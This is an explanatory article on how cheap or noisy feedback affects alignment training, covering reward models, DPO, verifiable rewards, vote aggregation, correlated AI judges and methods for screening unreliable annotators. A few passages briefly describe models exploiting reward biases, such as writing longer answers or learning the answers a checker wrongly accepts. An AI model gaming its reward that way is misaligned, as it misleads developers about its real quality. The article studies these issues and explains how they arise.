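# When cheap feedback is worse than no feedback in alignment training

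## What feedback does in training, and three ways it can be worse than none

After pretraining, its first stage of training, a language model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers make it a better one with further training, much of which relies on feedback, meaning an annotator's judgments of the model's answers. The annotator can be a person, a program or another model. Alignment training, the part of this work meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, needs a great many judgments. Careful ones are expensive, so developers also use cheap ones. Some of these are wrong, and past some point the errors make cheap feedback worse than none.

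Anthropic has published a large collection of human judgments called HH-RLHF. Each entry, called a preference pair, has two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. In one entry, the prompt is "Square root of 9" and the label marks the response "Is that 3.16." as better than "3". *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), a paper on how models handle multiple-choice questions with no right option, prints the pair as an example of flawed data. The annotator may have clicked the wrong button, misread the task, or liked the chattier reply, but the training software gets only the label and not the reason for it.

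### From a label to a model's behavior

The standard way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then fit a reward model, usually a copy of the resulting model altered to output a single number that rates a response. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

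The label enters at the second step. Fitting a reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means making the labels in the data as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

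Suppose the reward model already gives "3" a score of 2 and "Is that 3.16." a score of 0. The formula gives a correct label a probability of 0.88, so the correction to the gap between the scores would be only 1 − 0.88, or 0.12. The actual label is wrong and has a probability of only 0.12, so the correction is 0.88, which is about seven times as large and in the wrong direction. The better the reward model already separates right answers from wrong ones, the larger the mistaken correction from each wrong label.

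One label among many thousands still has very little effect, because labels on similar pairs counteract it. If a share p of those labels favors the right answer and the reward model cannot tell the pairs apart, their effects cancel when the right answer scores ln(p / (1 − p)) points higher than the wrong one. This gap is 2.9 points when 95% of labels are correct and 1.1 when 75% are. At 50% it is zero, and below that the wrong answer gets the higher score.

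In the third step, the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and developers set its strength with a number β. Lambert shows that perfect optimization would multiply each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The odds between two responses therefore change by a factor of e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. With β at 0.1, a mistaken gap of half a point multiplies the odds in favor of the worse answer by about 148. Real training stops short of that optimum, but small errors in the scores can still cause large changes in behavior. The errors also spread, because the reward model scores answers to questions that no annotator saw.

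*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on each pair, without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each score with β times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability the language model now gives the response divided by the probability it gave before training. The square-root label would still raise "Is that 3.16." relative to "3", and the correction would still be lopsided. As Lambert points out, plain DPO also gives every pair equal weight, so a label the annotator agonized over counts as much as an obvious one.

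For questions with checkable answers, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. No annotator compares responses, so the square-root mistake could not arise in that form, but checkers can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of such errors, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal but may not match as strings of characters.

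A common RLVR method samples several answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the reference answer is "1/2" and the model produces "1/2", "0.5", "2" and "1/4". A checker that requires an exact string match gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the other three. Training then discourages the correct "0.5" as much as the incorrect "2".

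### What makes feedback cheap

Feedback is cheap when the annotator earns little, spends a minute on a question that needs twenty, cannot run the code or look up the claim, or does not know the subject. It is cheaper still when software produces it.

Developers buy human judgments from data vendors, who organize the workers and deliver labels in batches. They also collect judgments from their own users, who click a thumb up or down or choose between two responses. Other feedback comes from programs, such as test results, and from AI models that compare responses the way a human annotator would. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the price of an AI label at less than a cent. Developers often use a cheap source because a better one is too expensive or doesn't exist. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues,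 2026) describes this problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an imperfect checker is used because a perfect one is often too expensive or technically impossible.

The price of feedback is at best a weak guide to its accuracy, meaning the share of an annotator's judgments that match the correct or intended answer. A test that a function returns 55 for the tenth Fibonacci number costs almost nothing and is practically never wrong about that number. A user who rejects a restaurant suggestion does so in a second and knows better than any expert whether it suited them. An expensive specialist can still misread a question late in the day. Developers who want to know how accurate a source is have to test it against gold labels, which are judgments that someone has carefully verified.

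Even that test assumes that each pair has a correct label. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, went through entries in HH-RLHF and sorted the reasons a label might be unreliable. Some labels were plain mistakes. Others were matters of taste. When a user asked for more places to visit in San Diego, one response suggested Legoland and the zoo, and the other suggested shopping and craft beer. The better answer depends on the user, so a label for that pair can't be accurate or inaccurate until the developer says whose preference the model should follow. In other pairs, both responses were bad. One user asked whether to rob a neighbor's house late at night, and both responses went along with it. The original annotators had to pick one because they had no "both are bad" option, and more careful annotators with the same two choices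 could not have done much better.

### Worse than what?

"Worse than no feedback" can mean several things, and a batch of labels can be worse in one sense while being useful in another.

The leave-out comparison is between training on all the data and training on the same data without the batch. The no-training comparison is between the model after training on the feedback and the same model before. The same-budget comparison is between training on the batch and training on the smaller amount of careful feedback that the same money would have bought.

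In an invented example, a model scores 60 on a test before any feedback, 64 after training on a cheap batch alone, 70 after training on a careful set alone, and 68 after training on both. The cheap batch passes the no-training comparison, 64 against 60, but fails the leave-out comparison, 68 against 70. In a second example, adding 5,000 crowd labels at $1 each to the careful set raises the score from 70 to 71, but spending the same $5,000 on 500 expert labels at $10 each would have raised it to 73. The crowd labels therefore pass the leave-out comparison but fail the same-budget one.

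The arithmetic of the reward model shows how the first of these can happen. Labels that are 75% correct produce a reward gap of 1.1 points in the right direction, which is better than nothing. Mixing them in equal numbers with careful labels that are 95% correct makes the combined data 85% correct and gives a gap of 1.7 points, compared with 2.9 from the careful labels alone. But more labels also make the estimate steadier, which may well be worth the narrower gap if the careful set is tiny. Under the leave-out comparison, the same batch can therefore help a developer who has little other data and hurt one who has plenty of good data.

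The right comparison depends on the decision the developer faces. A developer who has already paid for the labels needs the leave-out comparison, while one about to sign a contract with a vendor needs the same-budget comparison. The no-training comparison shows whether training made the model worse, which matters most when no other feedback is available. Failing it is the most serious result, because the developer would have had a better model without training. Failing the same-budget comparison is much less serious, because the feedback may have helped even though the money could have helped more if spent differently.

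Each comparison has its own break-even accuracy, the accuracy at which using the feedback does exactly as well as the alternative. A break-even figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which comparison it refers to.

### Random and systematic error

Two annotators with the same accuracy can have very different effects on a model, because it matters which judgments they get wrong.

A random error depends on nothing in the question or the response except which answer is correct. Egashira and colleagues model random errors in a checker by flipping the reward with a fixed probability. An annotator who misclicks on one pair in ten, whatever the pair is about, also makes random errors. A systematic error depends on some feature of the question or the response, so a model can learn it. An annotator who always picks the longer response when unsure makes systematic errors. So does a checker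 that accepts any answer containing a certain keyword.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that AI judges often reject right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?" If another judge rejected just as many right answers, but scattered over all kinds of questions, it would have the same accuracy. Only the first kind of error could teach a model that answering questions about countries is not rewarded.

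The reward model can fit only patterns that appear in the text, and random labeling errors leave none. They shrink the gap between good and bad answers, as in the calculation above, but with enough labels the good answers still score higher as long as more than half the labels are right. If the annotator habitually chooses long answers, the reward model can learn that pattern, and more labels from the same source only make it fit the pattern more closely. Reinforcement learning then optimizes for whatever scores well, and writing longer answers is an easy way to raise the score. The annotator's error rate can also change during training, as Egashira and colleagues note for checkers, because a model may learn to produce the answers that the checker gets wrong, so an accuracy figure from before training may not hold by the end.

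Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data "low-noise and high-bias", which roughly means that people make more random errors and AI models more systematic ones. This is a reasonable starting guess, but people make systematic errors too. Lambert's list of things to watch for in human preference data includes a taste for long answers, certain formatting and flattery. We can't tell from the square-root label alone which kind of error it was. The error was random if the annotator misclicked, but systematic if the annotator tended to reward replies that sounded like conversation, in which case the same tendency probably affects the rest of that person's labels.

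### Filtering, reweighting and withholding

A developer who suspects a source of feedback has several options besides using it unchanged. One is filtering, which removes the judgments that seem bad and keeps the rest. A common way to find bad judgments is to look for labels that disagree with a reward model's scores. This might well catch the square-root pair if the mistake was a slip. It works much less well on systematic errors, because a reward model fitted to the same labels will have learned the same errors, and its scores will match the bad labels. Yeh and colleagues also describe proposals to flip suspicious labels instead of deleting them. Flipping helps more than deleting when the suspicion is right, but does more harm when it is wrong, because it turns a good label into an error instead of just losing it.

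Reweighting keeps the judgments but gives some of them less weight. A developer might count each crowd label a third as much as an expert's. A related adjustment, conservative DPO, assumes that a fixed percentage of all labels are wrong. If that percentage is 10, the training target for the square-root pair is a 90% preference for the labeled winner instead of 100%. This stops a single label from making the model widen the gap between the two answers without limit, but the target still favors the labeled winner even when the label is wrong.

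Withholding leaves a whole source out of training. It is crude, but it requires only an estimate of the source's overall quality, without having to identify each bad label. Developers already do something like this with paid human data. In the vendor contracts Lambert describes, labels arrive weekly over about six weeks, and teams expect to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones because of quality problems. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

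## When an extra vote makes the combined answer worse

A developer who doubts a label can also ask more annotators about the same item and combine their answers into one label, most simply by majority vote. Researchers call this aggregation. An extra vote can make the combined label less accurate than the best annotator's label alone. Voting theory shows when this happens for a single question with two possible answers, such as which response in a preference pair is better.

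### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a jury that votes by majority reaches the right verdict. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list the assumptions. One of two options is correct, and beforehand each is equally likely to be the correct one. Every voter has the same probability p of being right. The voters are also independent, so one voter's mistake has no bearing on whether another makes one. With an odd number n of voters, the probability that the majority is right is then

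P(majority right) = Σ C(n, h) p^h (1 − p)^(n − h), summed over h from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick which h voters are right.

If p is above 50%, this probability rises with n and approaches certainty. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If p is below 50%, the probability falls as n grows and approaches zero. When each voter is right 40% of the time, majorities of those sizes are right 35.2%, about 25% and about 2% of the time.

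When two voters join an existing group, they can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote. They correct a wrong verdict if both are right, and overturn a right verdict if both are wrong. The group's other votes cancel out, leaving one deciding vote. If each voter is right with probability p, the chance of correcting a wrong verdict is therefore proportional to (1 − p)p², and the chance of overturning a right one to p(1 − p)². A correction is more likely exactly when p is above one half.

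### A good annotator outvoted

Real annotators are not equally accurate, so adding votes can make the majority less accurate. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time, and two others join who are each right 60% of the time, with all three making errors independently. The two new annotators correct the first when the first is wrong and both of them are right, which happens 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6% of the time. They overrule a right answer when both of them are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4% of the time. The majority of three is therefore right 90 + 3.6 − 14.4 = 79.2% of the time, almost 11 points less than the first annotator alone, even though both new annotators are better than a coin flip.

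The newcomers break even when rescues and spoilings are equally common. If the first annotator's accuracy is p and each newcomer's is q, this means (1 − p)q² = p(1 − q)², or

(q / (1 − q))² = p / (1 − p)

With p at 90%, the right side is 9, so q / (1 − q) is 3 and q is 75%. This is the break-even accuracy for a leave-out comparison, which compares the majority of three with the first annotator alone. The accuracy that each of the two newcomers needs rises with the first annotator's, from 67% when that annotator is right 80% of the time to 91% when they are right 99% of the time.

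Weaker annotators can still help if there are enough of them. Grofman and colleagues generalize Condorcet's theorem to show that, however accuracies vary, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows, as long as the accuracies average more than 50%. In a small group, though, an average above 50% doesn't guarantee that the majority is usually right. If one annotator is always right and two are each right 28% of the time, their accuracies average 52%, but their majority is right only 48% of the time.

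### Weighting the votes

Suppose the annotator who is 90% accurate prefers response A, and the two who are 60% accurate prefer B. If A is better, the probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is therefore four times as likely to be the better response, but a majority vote picks B.

The same arithmetic gives a better rule. Each independent vote multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen option by p / (1 − p), where p is now that voter's own accuracy. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the best rule gives each vote a weight of log(p / (1 − p)) and picks the option with the larger total. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) states this as a theorem and credits the proof to earlier work by Shapley and to *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous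 Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982).

With natural logarithms, the 90% annotator's vote weighs 2.20 and each 60% vote weighs 0.41. The two 60% votes together weigh 0.81, so they can never outvote the 90% annotator, and the accuracy of the combined label returns to 90%. It had fallen only because all three votes were counted equally. The break-even accuracy is 75% because a vote at that accuracy weighs 1.10, so two of them exactly balance the 90% annotator's vote.

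In this example it is best to ignore the newcomers, but in other groups weak votes are useful. Shapley and Grofman describe a group with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. Either strong member alone gets 90.0%, a simple majority gets 87.7%, and a weighted vote gets 92.7%. In the weighted vote, the two strong members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

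The difference between the two rules persists as the group grows. The table starts with one annotator at 90% and adds independent annotators at 60%.

| Annotators at 60% added | Simple majority | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 81.4% | 90.6% |
| 20 | 86.1% | 92.3% |
| 32 | 90.1% | 94.2% |

A simple majority vote needs 32 extra people to return to its starting accuracy. The weighted vote's accuracy never falls below 90%, and it starts to improve once there are enough extra people to outweigh the first annotator, which takes six if they all agree.

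The formula gives an annotator with 50% accuracy a weight of zero, and anyone below 50% a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other option. Someone who is wrong 90% of the time is therefore as useful as someone who is right 90% of the time, provided the developer knows how accurate they are.

That proviso matters because developers have to estimate accuracies, and the estimates are imperfect. Li and Liu (2015) note in *Cheaper and Better* that a larger crowd would never do worse with perfect knowledge and ideal weights, but that with estimated accuracies each extra worker also adds noise. They simulated 31 workers of varying accuracy and tested each on 10 questions with known answers. They then compared a weighted vote of all the top-scoring workers the budget allowed with a weighted vote of a smaller selected group. The selected group, which always had fewer than 10 members, was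 more accurate.

### Spammers and hammers

In a large crowdsourcing project, most workers may contribute almost nothing. Karger, Oh and Shah (2013), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, asked how many votes per item such a crowd needs. One of their models has only two kinds of worker: a "hammer" is always right, and a "spammer" answers at random. They sum up the quality of any crowd in one number:

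Q = E[(2p − 1)²]

Q is the average of (2p − 1)² over the workers. A worker who is right 50% of the time contributes 0, one who is right 60% of the time contributes 0.04, one who is right 90% of the time contributes 0.64, and one who is always right contributes 1. In the spammer-hammer model, Q is the share of hammers.

Suppose an item gets n votes. About Qn of them come from hammers and go to the right answer. The spammers' votes mostly cancel out, but by chance they leave a surplus of roughly √n for one answer. The hammers win reliably only if Qn is well above √n, so a simple majority needs on the order of 1/Q² votes. Someone who knew which workers were hammers could ignore everyone else and would have to guess only when no hammer had voted. This happens with probability (1 − Q)^n, or roughly e^(−Qn), so on the order of 1/Q votes would be enough.

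The gap is large when hammers are rare. If one worker in ten is a hammer, reaching a 1% error rate takes about 540 votes per item with a simple majority and 38 if you know who the hammers are. If one in twenty is a hammer, the figures are about 2,160 and 77.

Majority voting needs so many people here because some members of the crowd are more accurate than others. A crowd in which everyone is right 66% of the time also has a Q of about 0.1, but a simple majority vote among about 50 of them gets the error rate down to 1%.

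Karger and colleagues' own method achieves the 1/Q rate without knowing in advance who is reliable. It gives more weight to workers whose answers on other items match the weighted answers of their peers, then recalculates the answers and the weights several times. The researchers proved that no method can improve on this rate for every crowd of a given quality, even if it chooses each new question based on earlier answers. However, each worker must answer enough items, roughly 1/Q or more, to reveal how reliable they are. If workers answer only a handful each, the guarantee falls back to 1/Q².

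These results describe how the number of votes needed grows as the crowd gets worse, but the exact guarantee is very conservative. With one hammer in ten workers and a 1% error rate, it requires about 1,700 votes per item, more than simple majority voting needs. The method did much better in practice. In a test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 28 workers compared colors in 50 questions. Their estimated Q was about 0.175, and the method overtook majority voting at around eight votes per item.

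### Judges that make the same mistakes

All of these results assume that annotators err independently. If the two 60% annotators in the earlier example always gave the same answer, they would decide every vote, and the majority would be right 60% of the time instead of 79.2%. Their break-even accuracy would rise from 75% to 90%, because they would have to be as accurate as the annotator they overrule.

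Log-odds weights can fail in the same way. Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time have a combined weight of 2.77, enough to outvote one who is right 90% of the time. If all three are independent, the combined label is right 92.8% of the time. If the two less accurate annotators always agree, it is right only 80% of the time, even though each weight matches that annotator's accuracy. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating a cluster of correlated voters as a single voter with one weight.

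This can happen even when annotators don't copy one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points to common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of viewing the question. A misleading question can make most voters less than 50% likely to be right, and on that question more votes make the result worse, as in the second half of Condorcet's theorem. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of items but only 15% of the time on the rest, perhaps because a polished wrong answer fools nearly everyone. Their overall accuracy is 75%. If their errors were independent, a majority of nine would be right 95% of the time. Instead it is right 80% of the time, and adding more annotators would not help, because the majority is almost always wrong on the misleading items.

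AI judges seem especially prone to this. Gupta and Joshi's survey of checkers cites a finding from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

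To count effective votes, Kohli first measured how strongly each two judges' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. The average, φ, was 0.391. The number of effective votes among k judges is then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average error of the nine-judge panel varies by chance as much as that of 2.18 independent judges would. At the same level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

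The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single model, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but voted independently, the majority reached about 94%. Removing one judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases, including a 1.3-point gain from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the majority's accuracy only to 72.2%, since weighting cannot add information that all the judges lack.

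Choosing judges from different developers did not solve the problem either. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. This matters to developers who keep only the labels on which several judges agree, or who use a committee of reward models to clean preference data.

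Some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because people often disagree about these pairs too. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole effect, since the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs with known better responses, they were worth 1.99 votes, and the panel got 92.7% right while the best single judge got 95.5%. Kohli could identify that judge only because the correct answers were available, and a developer labeling new data wouldn't have them.

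Errors are even more strongly correlated among newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent votes. A panel of ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, was worth about 3.7. But the strong models' majority was right 93.3% of the time, against 60.3% for the ten, partly because ties counted as errors. A panel with a low number of effective votes can therefore still be accurate, but it adds little to what one of its members would have provided.

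Hossain and colleagues also found that strong and weak models make few of the same errors, so they added three Gemini models and five small open ones to the three strong judges. On RewardBench, the strong judges averaged 92% and the small ones 66%. Enlarging the panel there increased the number of effective votes but lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the strong judges averaged only 71% and the small ones 65%, and enlarging the panel raised accuracy from 68.0% to 71.3%. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they fit the calculation for the 90% annotator, in which weaker votes do the most harm when added to much better ones.

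## Finding and discarding unreliable annotators

To weight annotators' votes or decide whom to drop, researchers need an estimate of each annotator's accuracy. In crowdsourcing, they get these estimates either by comparing annotators with one another or by mixing in questions whose answers the researchers already know.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had patient records in mind, where several observers may assess the same patient and nobody knows the true answer. Their algorithm estimates the true answers and each observer's error rates together:

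1. Guess each item's label by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each annotator gave each answer to each kind of item. These rates form the annotator's confusion matrix.
3. Re-estimate every label, using the confusion matrices to decide how much each vote counts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In this invented example, three annotators mark ten responses as good or bad.

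| Responses | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | good | good | good | good |
| 6 and 7 | bad | good | bad | bad |
| 8 and 9 | bad | bad | good | bad |
| 10 | bad | good | good | good |

The majority vote makes six responses good and four bad. Measured against those labels, A rejected one of the six good responses and made no other mistake. B and C each approved all six good responses but also two of the four bad ones, so their approval means less than A's rejection. For response 10, the algorithm multiplies the share of responses of each kind by the probability of each vote:

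- If it is good: 0.6 × 1/6 × 1 × 1 = 0.1
- If it is bad: 0.4 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.1

The two are equal, so the algorithm now counts response 10 as half good and half bad. This makes A look more accurate, and B and C less so. The probability that response 10 is bad rises to 74% in the next round, then to 86%, and keeps climbing toward 100%. By the end, the algorithm estimates that A made no mistakes and that B and C each approved three of five bad responses. It has overruled a majority without any gold label, but it could be wrong, since A may have misjudged response 10.

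The algorithm keeps a confusion matrix for each annotator because a single accuracy figure can mislead. Ipeirotis (2011) describes a crowd worker who labeled websites with the film ratings G or X. The worker answered "G" for 99.9% of the G sites and 99.2% of the X sites. If nine in ten sites were G, this worker would be about 90% accurate, but the labels would provide almost no information.

The method fails when the majority shares an error. If B and C both approve whatever is long, they always agree, so they form the majority on every item. The first round gives them perfect ratings and rates A by how often A agrees with them, and further rounds change nothing. AI judges with strongly correlated errors, like those Kohli tested, could cause the same failure.

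It also needs enough labels. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, simulated a few good annotators among many who answered at random. When each annotator labeled only a few items, Dawid and Skene's algorithm did about as well as a majority vote. It did worse when one of the two answers was rare, because there were too few examples of that answer to estimate how annotators labeled them. If every item has only one label, there is no agreement to count, so rating annotators takes a different method.

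### How certain the estimates are

A worker who gets one of three items wrong has the same estimated error rate as one who gets ten of 30 wrong. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2013), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, use this example to argue that requesters should know how uncertain an estimate is before they fire anyone. With three items, a standard 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 6% to 79%. With 30, it runs from 19% to 51%, which still includes the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

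Joglekar and colleagues calculate such intervals without any known answers, from how often pairs of workers agree. Two workers agree on a two-option item when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and their error rates are e₁ and e₂, the probability of agreement is

q₁₂ = e₁e₂ + (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)

Three workers give three such equations, and solving them for the first worker gives

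e₁ = 1/2 − √[(q₁₂ − 1/2)(q₁₃ − 1/2) / (2(q₂₃ − 1/2))]

If workers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the formula gives error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Each agreement rate has a margin of error, which the researchers use to calculate an interval for each worker's error rate.

The formula assumes that every worker is wrong less than half the time. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because nobody can tell from agreement alone whether a crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong. Workers with error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% would agree with one another exactly as often as workers with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

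The independence assumption failed in all three real datasets that Joglekar and colleagues used, because workers tended to make mistakes on the same hard items. In two of the datasets, the intervals still contained the worker's measured error rate at least as often as they should have. In the third, where students graded one another's assignments, the intervals were somewhat too narrow, but only at confidence levels below 70%.

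### What test questions cost

Test questions with known answers, or gold questions, compare annotators with the truth instead of with one another, so they can expose a mistake that everyone shares. But it takes many of them to measure one person. On two-option questions, a coin-flipper's score has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points after n questions. A worker who is d points better than chance is therefore two standard errors above a coin-flipper when

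n = (100/d)²

This comes to 25 questions for a worker who is right 70% of the time, 100 for one at 60%, and 400 for one at 55%. Even after 400 questions, about half of the workers whose true accuracy is 55% would score below 55% by chance. At $1 per label, the low end of Lambert's price range, those 400 questions cost $400 per worker, not counting the expert's time preparing the answers.

Every test question also uses up an answer that the worker could have given on an item the developer needs labeled. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for numerical estimates such as prices. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) summarizes their rule of thumb, which sets the number of test questions at the square root of the number of labels the worker provides. A worker who provides 100 labels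 would get ten test questions, and only a worker who provides 160,000 would get 400. The rule aims for the best combined answers, which don't require certainty about each worker.

Some projects spend much more on checking. *QAScore* (2022) had crowd workers evaluate machine-written questions, and nine of the 20 questions in each task were there only for quality control. Developers can't save money by reusing a small set of control questions, because workers notice the repeats and flag them.

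Gold questions can also be faulty. *SemStyle* (2018), a paper on image captions, used workers from CrowdFlower, a platform that hid test questions in each task and required 70% accuracy on them. Workers kept failing a few of the questions, which the researchers had to revise or remove. The researchers also added items to the test set on which three annotators had agreed. This is an easy way to get more gold questions, but any mistake that all three annotators made becomes an official answer.

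A developer who chooses the items well may need far fewer gold labels. In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) consider a crowd in which some workers are always right and the others may answer in any way, including all making the same mistake. When nearly everyone agrees on an item, their algorithm accepts the answer. When the crowd splits, it gets the correct label from an expert and drops every worker who got the item wrong. If 40% of the workers are perfect and an item splits the crowd 70 to 30, the perfect workers must be among the 70, because they all gave the same answer and there are too many of them to fit in the 30. Dropping the other 30 raises their share from 40% to 57%.

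The algorithm needs at most 2/α gold labels for the whole crowd, where α is the share of perfect workers. When α is about 40%, one gold label is enough. When α is 10%, the algorithm needs at most 20, while random testing takes 25 per worker just to identify those who are right 70% of the time.

The saving depends heavily on assuming perfect workers. One wrong answer proves that a worker isn't perfect, but a worker who is right 90% of the time would also fail such a test at least occasionally, probably more often on items that workers disagree on.

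For crowds with no perfect workers, Awasthi and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find the good workers without any gold labels, as long as they make up more than half the crowd and everyone else makes at least four times as many mistakes. If good workers are wrong at most 5% of the time and bad ones at least 20%, two good workers disagree on at most 10% of items, while a good worker and a bad one disagree on at least 15%. The good workers therefore form the largest group whose members mostly agree. If most of the crowd is bad in the same way, the largest group consists of bad workers instead.

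### Deciding whom to drop

The simplest rule is a pass mark like CrowdFlower's 70%. With ten two-option test questions, 17% of workers who guess at random would pass, and 12% of workers with a true accuracy of 80% would fail. A pass mark can also miss workers who give nearly the same answer every time. The worker who rated nearly every website G would pass easily if most of the test sites were G.

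Raykar and Yu use a spammer score that detects this worker. The score is the square of Youden's index, J, which is the rate at which an annotator says yes when yes is correct minus the rate at which they say yes when it is not. A perfect annotator scores 1, and one whose answers are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The website rater has a J of about 0.008 and a score of about 0.00006. For an annotator who answers both kinds of item correctly with probability p, J² equals (2p − 1)², which Karger and colleagues average to measure a crowd's quality.

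Raykar and Yu's algorithm is a version of Dawid and Skene's that presumes each annotator is a spammer until the labels show otherwise. It drops those who still look like spammers, re-estimates everything and repeats. In a simulation with five good annotators and up to 100 spammers, it identified almost 90% of the spammers. On four real tasks with known answers, the labels had these accuracies:

| Task | Annotators | Median labels each | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Raykar and Yu | Annotators dropped |
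|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 39 | 108 | 76% | 90% | 91% | 11 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 164 | 20 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 12 |
| Order of events | 76 | 16 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 3 |
| Emotional tone of headlines | 38 | 20 | 80% | 86% | 86% | 1 |

Nearly all of the improvement over majority voting comes from estimating the confusion matrices. Also dropping unreliable annotators adds at most one point, because Dawid and Skene's algorithm already gives a spammer's votes almost no influence. A developer who has already paid for the labels gains little by deleting the spammers' labels, but can save money by not hiring them again.

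Li and Liu go further and drop some workers who are probably better than chance. On two-option items, a worker who gets a share w of n test questions right receives the score

g = (2w − 1)² − 4w(1 − w) / (n − 1)

The subtracted term corrects for luck in a short test. The score of a group, F, is the sum of its members' scores divided by the square root of the group's size. Li and Liu prove that the expected share of wrong labels from a weighted vote is at most e^(−F²/2), so a higher F gives a lower limit on errors. Their method ranks the workers by g and keeps the top-ranked group with the highest F. Here is how it would treat six workers after ten test questions:

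| Worker | Correct out of 10 | Worker's score g | F with this worker and all those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.78 |

The method keeps the first four workers, while a 70% pass mark would keep all six. The limit on errors is useful for comparing groups but too loose to predict accuracy. For these four workers, it guarantees only that at most about 67% of the labels are wrong.

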